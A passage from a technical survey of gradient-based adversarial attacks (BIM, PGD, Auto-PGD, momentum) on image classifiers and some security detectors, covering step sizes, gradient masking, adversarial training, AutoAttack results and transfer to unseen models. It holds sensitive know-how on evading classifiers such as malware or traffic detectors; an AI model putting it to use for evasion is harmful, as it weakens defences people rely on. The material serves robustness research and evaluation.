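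*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in classifiers that decided whether a voter had marked a bubble on a scanned ballot, using images of 40 by 50 pixels. PGD and two related attacks failed against three convolutional networks, which kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. The networks had no added defence. The attacks failed because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero, and a version of DLR adapted to two labels fixed this. This matters for network security because many traffic detectors are also accurate two-label classifiers, and some results on vehicle networks resemble a stuck attack.

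### Overshooting and going in circles

BIM's steps never get shorter. If the loss peaks where a feature has risen by 0.1 and the step size α is 0.25, the feature rises by 0.25, returns to its original value, and keeps alternating between the two until the last iteration.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain this by rewriting the sign step as an ordinary gradient step that multiplies each slope gᵢ by α/|gᵢ|. The multiplier is 100α at a slope of 0.01 and 10,000α at 0.0001, so it grows as the loss flattens near a peak, where it should shrink. They instead use a multiplier for each pixel that never increases, together with a step size that decreases over time. They prove that a version with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, approaches the maximum if the loss is concave, or shaped like a single dome.

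Tao and colleagues assume that the loss is concave inside the box because the box is small. But Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks inside such boxes, with lower loss between them, which is impossible for a concave function. Tao and colleagues also report that BIM's success rate fell from 37.1% after 2 iterations to 15.5% after 20. But they made the images on one network and measured success on another, so the fall does not show that extra steps weaken BIM against the network used to make them.

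On that network, extra steps are more often wasted than harmful. BIM has no randomness, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues found that this happens often at the edge of the box, where the attack typically alternates between two points while the loss keeps rising towards a peak outside. They attacked twelve defended image classifiers for up to 1,000 iterations, with α = ε/4. They call the attack PGD, but it starts at the original image, which makes it BIM. Stopping as soon as a point recurred gave exactly the same accuracy as the full run for all twelve models. It cut the number of iterations by about 90% or more on eight models, but by less than 2% on two others. When the attack succeeded, it usually took only two or three steps.

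A related problem arises when successive steps partly cancel. Ten equal steps in one direction move an attack ten step lengths from its start, while ten steps at right angles to one another move it only about three. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives an identity for PGD under the L2 norm that relates the net distance to the length of the steps and how well each pair agrees in direction. In that study, the steps had stable directions against models with ordinary supervised training, but unstable or opposing ones against models trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. A low success rate against such a model may therefore mean that the attack increased the loss inefficiently, even though adversarial examples exist within its budget.

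### Steps that never reach the edge

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) give a security example of an attack whose steps add up to less than ε. They attacked a small neural network with FGSM and PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature, and averaged the remaining accuracy over that range. FGSM's single step was the stronger attack on both datasets they used. Average accuracy on a dataset of phishing web addresses was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, and on the UNSW-NB15 traffic dataset it was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD.

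Rajhans and Khawarev's PGD took ten steps of 0.01. As described, it has no random start, so it can move a feature by at most 0.10, and for two thirds of the range of ε it had a smaller effective budget than FGSM. They trace the anomaly to the step size and describe it as a sensitivity on data scaled by standard deviation, but the same shortfall would occur on any scale if α were that small compared with ε.

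An attack may need many more steps to converge than to reach the edge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a step size of one brightness level. They also cite a case that needed a million iterations.

### Local maxima, random starts and restarts

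BIM always starts at the original input, so every run follows the same path. If that path ends at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than at some other point in the box, running the attack again gives the same result.

PGD's random start gives the attack a different path and can move the input off a small flat spot where the gradient is zero. The box stays centred on the original input, so a feature may have farther to move. If it starts at one edge, it has to move 2ε to reach the other, so the steps should add up to at least 2ε.

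A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if any run does. If a single run has a 20% chance of fooling the classifier on a given image, ten runs have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate from ten runs is therefore not comparable with a success rate from a single run.

To explore the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The final losses for a given image were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss dipped along a line between two of these end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD.

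The evidence for this is good but limited to ten images from two datasets. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be isolated, higher peaks in the loss that gradient methods seldom find. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same outcome, because a slightly higher loss can change the label of a borderline image.

Estimates of how much restarts help vary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit, particularly against models trained for robustness. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the size of change an attack needs by 10%, and that using at least ten works well. Doldo and colleagues saw much less benefit on seven defended CIFAR models, where jumping to a new random point after each cycle lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Restarts can't fix a gradient that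 is zero throughout the box or a step size that is far too small.

### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with long steps to explore the box and shortens them when progress stalls. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user chooses only the number of iterations.

The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. Each update then combines 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one, which damps sudden reversals. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these holds:

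- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long stretch first and then adjusts more often. APGD outputs the best point of the whole run, whereas BIM outputs the last.

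Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 defended models. On average, models kept 54.00% accuracy under APGD and 54.84% under the most consistent version of PGD, a modest gain for APGD.

Doldo and colleagues reached a different result. With 500 iterations per image, plain BIM lowered accuracy more than APGD on five of seven CIFAR models, by 7 to 12 points on four of them. APGD was stronger on the other two, by about 0.5 and 1.2 points. Gaps of up to 12 points are hard to reconcile with the earlier average of less than one. The settings may explain part of them, because they ran the public APGD code without tuning it and split its 500 iterations between five restarts. An evaluation can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail on it.

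### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they are of no use for making adversarial examples, although such examples still exist. The term comes from Papernot and colleagues. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for the case where the design of a defence necessarily has this effect, and describe three ways it can happen:

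- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the model has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence changes the input or the network at random.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, often because the defence runs a network many times in a loop.

Attackers can work around each of these defences. Some defences clean up an image before classifying it, using an operation that has no derivative. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can run the real operation forwards and treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence uses a long loop, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the gradient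 doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper. One of the other two defences was adversarial training with PGD, which showed no sign of gradient masking in any test.

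### Sanity checks

Researchers can find several faults in an attack by comparing its results with those of other attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, which Carlini and colleagues include in a longer set of checks. The main checks are below, with the faults they are most likely to expose.

| Check | Expected result | Possible fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare BIM or PGD with FGSM at the same ε | The iterated attack succeeds at least as often | Steps too short, zero gradients or a poor local maximum |
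| Raise ε | The success rate does not fall | α or the number of steps not adjusted to ε |
| Remove the limit on ε | 100% success | Zero or masked gradients |
| Double the number of iterations | No further gain | The attack had not converged |
| Compare with attacks that use no gradients, and with transfer | The white-box attack succeeds more often | Masked gradients |
| Try many random changes within ε | They find nothing that BIM missed | Masked gradients or a poor local maximum |

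The first two checks work because every point that FGSM can reach is also in BIM's box, and a larger box contains every smaller one. A perfect attack would therefore always pass, but a real one can occasionally fail on a single input without being faulty. FGSM can do worse at a larger ε because it overshoots, as the two-feature example showed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting the attack's progress on one input at each iteration. For BIM the loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller α may help.

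No single check is enough. An attack stuck on a zero gradient passes the doubling test because it fails as often with 2,000 iterations as with 1,000. Removing the limit on ε exposes the problem, which is how the fault in the ballot classifiers became visible.

The choice of gradient-free attack matters too. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. Its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold. Their ZOO attack estimates slopes by changing each input slightly and observing the output. Most of these changes didn't affect the output, and average accuracy on the phishing data stayed at 0.980, almost the same as with no attack. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced accuracy to 0.362.

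Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022) make the same objection to the five warning signs, which researchers had begun to treat as conclusive. They argue that defences based on random noise can hide their gradients without showing these signs. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (*Indicators of Attack Failure*, 2021) examine the optimisation instead of comparing success rates. Their six automatic indicators detect specific ways a gradient attack can fail, each with a corresponding fix. Two of these failures were new and affected many widely used attack implementations.

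## Experiments with full access to an image classifier

Much of the evidence about BIM's strength comes from white-box attacks on image classifiers, some trained normally and others trained to resist attack.

### The comparison on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class variant of BIM on Inception v3, a Google classifier with 1,000 labels. They attacked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which is not used for training, and varied the budget ε from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label ranked first, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct label ranked in the top five.

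Even at the smallest ε, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. A larger ε made little difference up to 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at 128. We can learn little about the classifier from that last fall, because at ε = 128 FGSM turns a mid-grey pixel black or white, and people can't recognise the picture either. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier.

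BIM made finer changes than FGSM, which left the picture recognisable even at large ε. It fooled the classifier more often than FGSM when ε was below 48, but did not improve above that. The least-likely-class variant made the classifier mislabel most images even at small ε.

The original paper shows these results as curves. A follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives exact figures for BIM. It used the same 50,000 images and an Inception v3 model that labelled about 78% of them correctly before any attack. The one-step attack in the table is FGSM aimed at the least likely label.

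| Attack | Top-1, ε = 2 | Top-1, ε = 4 | Top-1, ε = 8 | Top-1, ε = 16 | Top-5, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% | 57.2% |
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 28.8% |
| BIM, least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Single-step FGSM left top-1 accuracy between 31% and 37% for ε from 2 to 32, and BIM lowered it only slightly more. The difference was much larger in top-5 accuracy, because FGSM often left the correct label in second to fifth place, while BIM usually either pushed it out of the top five or failed to move it from first place.

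### An unexplained gap between two studies

The least-likely-class variant used the same box, step size and number of steps as BIM, and it left only 0.7% of images correctly classified at ε = 16. Adversarial examples therefore existed inside the box for nearly every image, but BIM failed to find them for about a quarter.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used BIM as a baseline for a new attack. By contrast with the earlier result, BIM fooled Inception v3 on every image tested at the same ε.

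| | Kurakin and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50,000, of which the network already misclassified about 22% | 1,000, all classified correctly before the attack |
| Label attacked | True label | True label |
| ε | 16 | 16 |
| α | 1 | 1.6 |
| Iterations | 20 | 10 |
| Images still classified correctly | 25.9% | 0% |

Accounting for the choice of images widens the gap. If the images that Kurakin and colleagues' network already misclassified stayed misclassified, BIM fooled it on about 67% of the rest, against 100% in Dong and colleagues' study. That study used only images that all its networks classified correctly. Such images are probably easier than average to recognise, which should make them harder to attack.

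The labels and the step size don't explain the gap either. Both studies attacked the true label, and when Dong and colleagues repeated the attack with α = 1, it again soon reached 100% as ε grew. Kurakin and colleagues took twice as many steps, which should have helped their attack.

The two studies may have used different trained copies of Inception v3, but the difference in their results is not limited to one copy. Kurakin and colleagues attacked three versions of Inception v3 and an Inception v4 on 1,000 random images, and BIM caused error rates between 73% and 79% on all four. In the later study, by Dong and colleagues, BIM caused error rates between 98.6% and 100% on four networks with ordinary training. FGSM was also stronger in the later study, with an error rate of 72% on Inception v3. The rate from the earlier study works out to about 55% after the same correction for images that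 the network already got wrong.

Vanishing gradients on very confident predictions do not explain this result, even though they would stall an attack on the true label but would not stall one aimed at the least likely label. FGSM uses the same gradient as BIM's first step. If that gradient had been zero for a quarter of the images, FGSM would have left them unchanged at every ε, and the classifier's accuracy under FGSM could not have fallen to almost zero at ε = 128.

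With the same architecture and ε, BIM fooled about two thirds of correctly classified images in one study and all of them in another, and none of these papers explains the difference. Its success rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on how vulnerable a network is.

### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training is the main defence researchers have tested against BIM. They generate adversarial examples throughout training and train the network to label them correctly. Kurakin and colleagues were the first to report using it on ImageNet; earlier work had used small datasets, such as handwritten digits.

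They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions, which they made using the network's current weights. They then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss:

Loss = (sum over 16 clean images + 0.3 × sum over 16 adversarial images) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

The adversarial images thus had about 23% of the total weight. Each had its own random ε of up to 16, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Kurakin and colleagues made the images with a single step towards the least likely label, which worked better in training than FGSM. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with ε = 16 for the attacks.

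| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| BIM, least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The network was almost as accurate against the kind of attack used in training as it was on clean images. It was 2.7 points less accurate against BIM than a network with no defence. That difference is too large to be sampling error with 50,000 images, although another training run might give a different figure. Doubling the number of filters in each layer brought accuracy on one-step examples close to accuracy on clean images, but none of the trained networks came close to their clean accuracy under iterated attacks.

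Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples. This took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust and reduced its accuracy on clean images. They suggested that robustness might require much larger networks.

### Label leaking

After training on ordinary FGSM examples, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify.

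Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, then makes one simple, predictable change to the image. A network that sees many such images in training can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassified it when the attack did not.

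The effect disappeared when the network was trained and tested with single steps towards the least likely label, since those steps don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, even though they do use the true label. The paper's proposed explanation is that an iterated attack's output is more varied and harder to predict. BIM's change depends on the gradients at every point along its path, so there is no single pattern for the network to learn.

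Label leaking can occur without raising accuracy above its level on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014. It leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing a defence using FGSM with the true label, and recommend using the network's own prediction instead.

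### Why one-step training fails

Label leaking can't explain why the network in the table failed against BIM, because its adversarial training examples were generated without the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) and found a more general problem.

One-step training lowers the loss at the single point that the attack reaches. Two different outcomes can produce the same low training loss. The loss can become low throughout the box, which is real robustness. Or it can curve so sharply near the original image that the gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attack, which then lands on a point with low loss while the loss stays high elsewhere in the box.

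Their measurements point to the second outcome. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network, so they had not vanished. They were instead misleading, which is a form of gradient masking.

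Tramèr and colleagues then split the budget of 16 in half, using the first half for a random step away from the original image and the second half for a gradient step from there. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack at ε = 16 | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
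| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Two gradient steps worked best on the ordinary network, but on the trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the original image.

The problem develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network as it trained on FGSM examples. FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts early in training, but by the end PGD raised it much more.

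### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average is over the data. BIM and PGD try to solve the inner maximisation, which means finding the point in each box where the loss is highest. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point, which is the outer minimisation. One-step training solves the inner problem badly, so it lowers the loss at the wrong point.

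Their procedure runs PGD on every image in a batch, then updates the weights on the resulting images as in ordinary training. The update treats each δ as fixed, even though the worst δ changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ maximises it exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in their experiments.

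For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A handwritten digit classifier was much easier to defend. With ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

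A small network could learn to classify clean digits, but when Mądry and colleagues trained it against PGD, it gave every image the same label. Training against PGD takes a larger network because the boundary between classes has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which makes it more complicated than a boundary that separates only the images themselves.

These results contradict the failed attempt on ImageNet, as Mądry and colleagues note. The two studies differed in several ways, and neither isolates which difference mattered. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, while ImageNet has 1,000. Mądry and colleagues also replaced every training image with an adversarial version, whereas Kurakin and colleagues replaced half and gave those less weight. Later work produced robust ImageNet classifiers, although only against smaller perturbations. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong,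 Rice and Kolter (2020) trained one that kept 43% accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 30% at ε = 4/255, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had tested up to ε = 16.

### The cost of iterated training

Ordinary training takes one gradient computation per batch. Seven-step PGD training takes eight, seven for the attack and one for the weights. One-step training takes two, so it should be about four times faster than seven-step PGD training. Wong and colleagues measured about the same ratio on CIFAR-10, where each pass through the data took 25 seconds with one-step training and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD.

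They also report a far larger difference in total training time, 12 minutes for the one-step method against 4,966 minutes (about 83 hours) for the original PGD method. Most of that difference comes from the one-step version's different network, fewer passes through the data and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than the attack. With the same changes, PGD training took 69 minutes.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The attack in the third column is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

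| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

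One-step training from a random point therefore came within five percentage points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. A test on handwritten digits suggests that this robustness does not come from masked gradients. Using an exact solver, Wong and colleagues proved that no change within ε = 0.1 could fool a small network on 96.8% of digits after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

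### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, a network becomes moderately robust, then its accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few passes through the data. Its accuracy on clean images and one-step examples stays high, so a researcher who tests only with FGSM would miss the collapse. To detect it, Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the earlier weights.

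They suggest that the cause is a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by only −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn to resist only those values. The changes PGD found when attacking a collapsed network tended to lie farther inside the box than those it found on a robust network. A random start produces values in between, but a step of 2ε removes them because it carries every pixel to the edge of the box, wherever it started.

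*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation: a random start shortens the total change, which keeps FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. If the direction of the step does not depend on the starting point, a step of ε from a random point gives a change about 18% shorter in straight-line distance than FGSM's. A step of 2ε gives no reduction. The failure at 16/255 therefore fits both explanations.

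A random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. At ε = 16/255, the same paper found that one-step training with a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th.

It isn't strictly necessary either. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network on plain FGSM examples and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network recovered each time and ended up robust. An occasional iterated attack was enough to correct the one-step training, with much less computation than using PGD throughout.

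### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

Accuracy under a single attack depends on how well that attack suits the network, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a common test with fixed settings. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run against each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores
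- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended networks whose output involves no randomness. For all but one, they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of them.

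PGD-trained networks held up well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy, and the network that Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack kept 43.2%, each about three points below its reported figure. Another network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 89.5%, but AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

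RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 networks on the leaderboard in July 2026 and compared them with undefended classifiers.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Best undefended classifier, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
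| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the L∞ norm classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and kept 75.3% accuracy under attack, 31 points more than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues in the same test. The network that led Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 table in 2020, with 59.5%, ranked 36th on RobustBench in April 2026. Croce and Hein credited some of the early progress to extra training data, and several later entries used millions of synthetic images. But every CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024 or earlier, so the record in mid-2026 was at least a year and a half old.

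Even the best defended network still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when the changes are small enough that people barely notice them. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images, though part of the gap to the best undefended classifiers exists because those use stronger designs. When Bunzel compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no accuracy figure was available for the exact one.

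### Whether plain BIM still serves as a test

Tests of image defences no longer regularly include plain BIM. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a typical recent defence paper, uses FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The paper does not use BIM, although PGD differs from BIM only in its random start.

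In Croce and Hein's results, the reliability of a single iterated attack varies widely. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left 44.8% accuracy, less than a point above the full AutoAttack result. On the network whose accuracy fell to zero, the same attack overestimated accuracy by almost 90 points. The attack's success rate alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

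BIM remains a useful addition to stronger attacks because it can still disprove a claim of robustness and sometimes beats Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is also harder to use outside image classification. Its standard settings assume at least ten labels, so anyone testing a two-label intrusion detector has to modify AutoAttack or use simpler attacks such as BIM and PGD.

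## Transfer to models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can't see a model's parameters or send it test inputs has to make adversarial examples on a surrogate and hope that they transfer. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give the example of a malware writer trying to evade a classifier they can't query. For years, many researchers considered BIM a poor choice for this attacker because early studies found that its examples fooled other models less often than FGSM's did. In later experiments, researchers attributed much of the difference to the small steps those studies used.

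### The first measurements on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between the four Inception models described earlier, two of which were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights. They used one model to alter 1,000 random ImageNet images with ε = 16, then ran the altered images through another.

Their main measure was the transfer rate. To compute it, they took the images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and found the share that the second network also misclassified. They also reported the second network's error rate on all 1,000 images. The table shows the results for the two copies of Inception v3.

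| Attack on the first copy | Error of the first copy | Transfer rate to the second | Error of the second | Top-5 error of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| BIM, least likely label | 100% | 13% | 32% | 12% |

The more often an attack fooled the first copy, the lower its transfer rate. FGSM's transfer rate was 10 to 21 percentage points higher than BIM's for all 12 ordered pairs of different networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that stronger attacks might transfer less well, possibly because iterated attacks overfit to one network's parameters, but did not investigate further. They also pointed out that poor transfer gives some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

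Part of the gap comes from how transfer is counted. FGSM fooled the first copy on fewer images, and these were probably the easiest to attack. An Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of images without any attack. If those images stay misclassified, FGSM newly fools the first copy on about 43 images in 100 and BIM on about 56. Multiplying these by the transfer rates gives about 24 images that fool both copies with FGSM and 26 with BIM. The gap in error rates on all images is similarly small for this pair, at one point, and ranges from 1 to 10 points across the 12 pairs.

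The top-5 errors still differ clearly between FGSM and BIM. Without an attack, the correct label is missing from the top five for about 6% of images. On the second copy, FGSM raised this to 28% and BIM raised it to 17%. The least-likely-class attack transferred badly on every measure. It fooled the first copy on practically every image but raised the second copy's top-1 error by only about ten points.

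### Momentum and the overfitting account

Dong and colleagues avoided the problem of counting by using 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The table gives success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception v3 with ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. The last column shows results for a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data.

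| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Their explanation treats an adversarial example as something the attacker trains, with the surrogate as the training data and the unseen network as the test data. FGSM underfits because it is based on the assumption that the loss rises in a straight line. BIM follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it can overfit. Networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between labels, but each also has small irregular regions of its own. An example in one of these regions will fool only that network.

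Momentum is meant to carry the attack past such regions. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack follows a running total g:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries stops one large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, which transferred best, every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest.

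The two-feature example used earlier to explain BIM shows the effect. After the first step, the slope in x₂ changes from positive to slightly negative, so BIM reverses x₂ at step 2. With momentum (μ = 1), the running total for x₂ is 0.17 after the first gradient and still positive, at 0.10, after the second, so x₂ keeps rising and reverses only at step 3. Both attacks succeed at step 3, but the momentum attack has a much smaller margin (m = 0.01, against 0.29 for BIM). Momentum increases this particular loss less effectively, but its smoother path may work better against other models.

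Dong and colleagues supported their account with two findings. As they raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10, BIM's success against unseen networks gradually fell, while the momentum version's stayed high. Momentum also made the attack's direction more stable, as measured by the cosine similarity of successive changes to the image, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

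Both findings have another possible explanation. The step size was ε divided by the number of iterations, so more iterations also meant shorter steps. With ε set to 16, a single step is FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel to the limit. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step goes the same way. If two steps go the opposite way, it ends up only 9.6 levels from its original value. BIM's total change therefore tends to be smaller than FGSM's, and momentum makes it larger by keeping pixels moving in the same direction. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that this larger change, measured by the L2 norm, might itself help transfer.

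### Where BIM transferred better than FGSM

Several results in the same paper don't fit a simple trade-off between strength and transfer. BIM transferred better than FGSM in two of the 12 pairs of undefended networks. Examples made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 35.8% of the time with BIM and 32.7% with FGSM. Examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 37.8% of the time with BIM and 32.6% with FGSM. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L2 budget, the iterated attack transferred better in six of the 12 pairs.

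The difference is much larger when the attacker uses several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, computed the cross-entropy loss from the average, and tested the examples on a held-out fourth network.

| Held-out network | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
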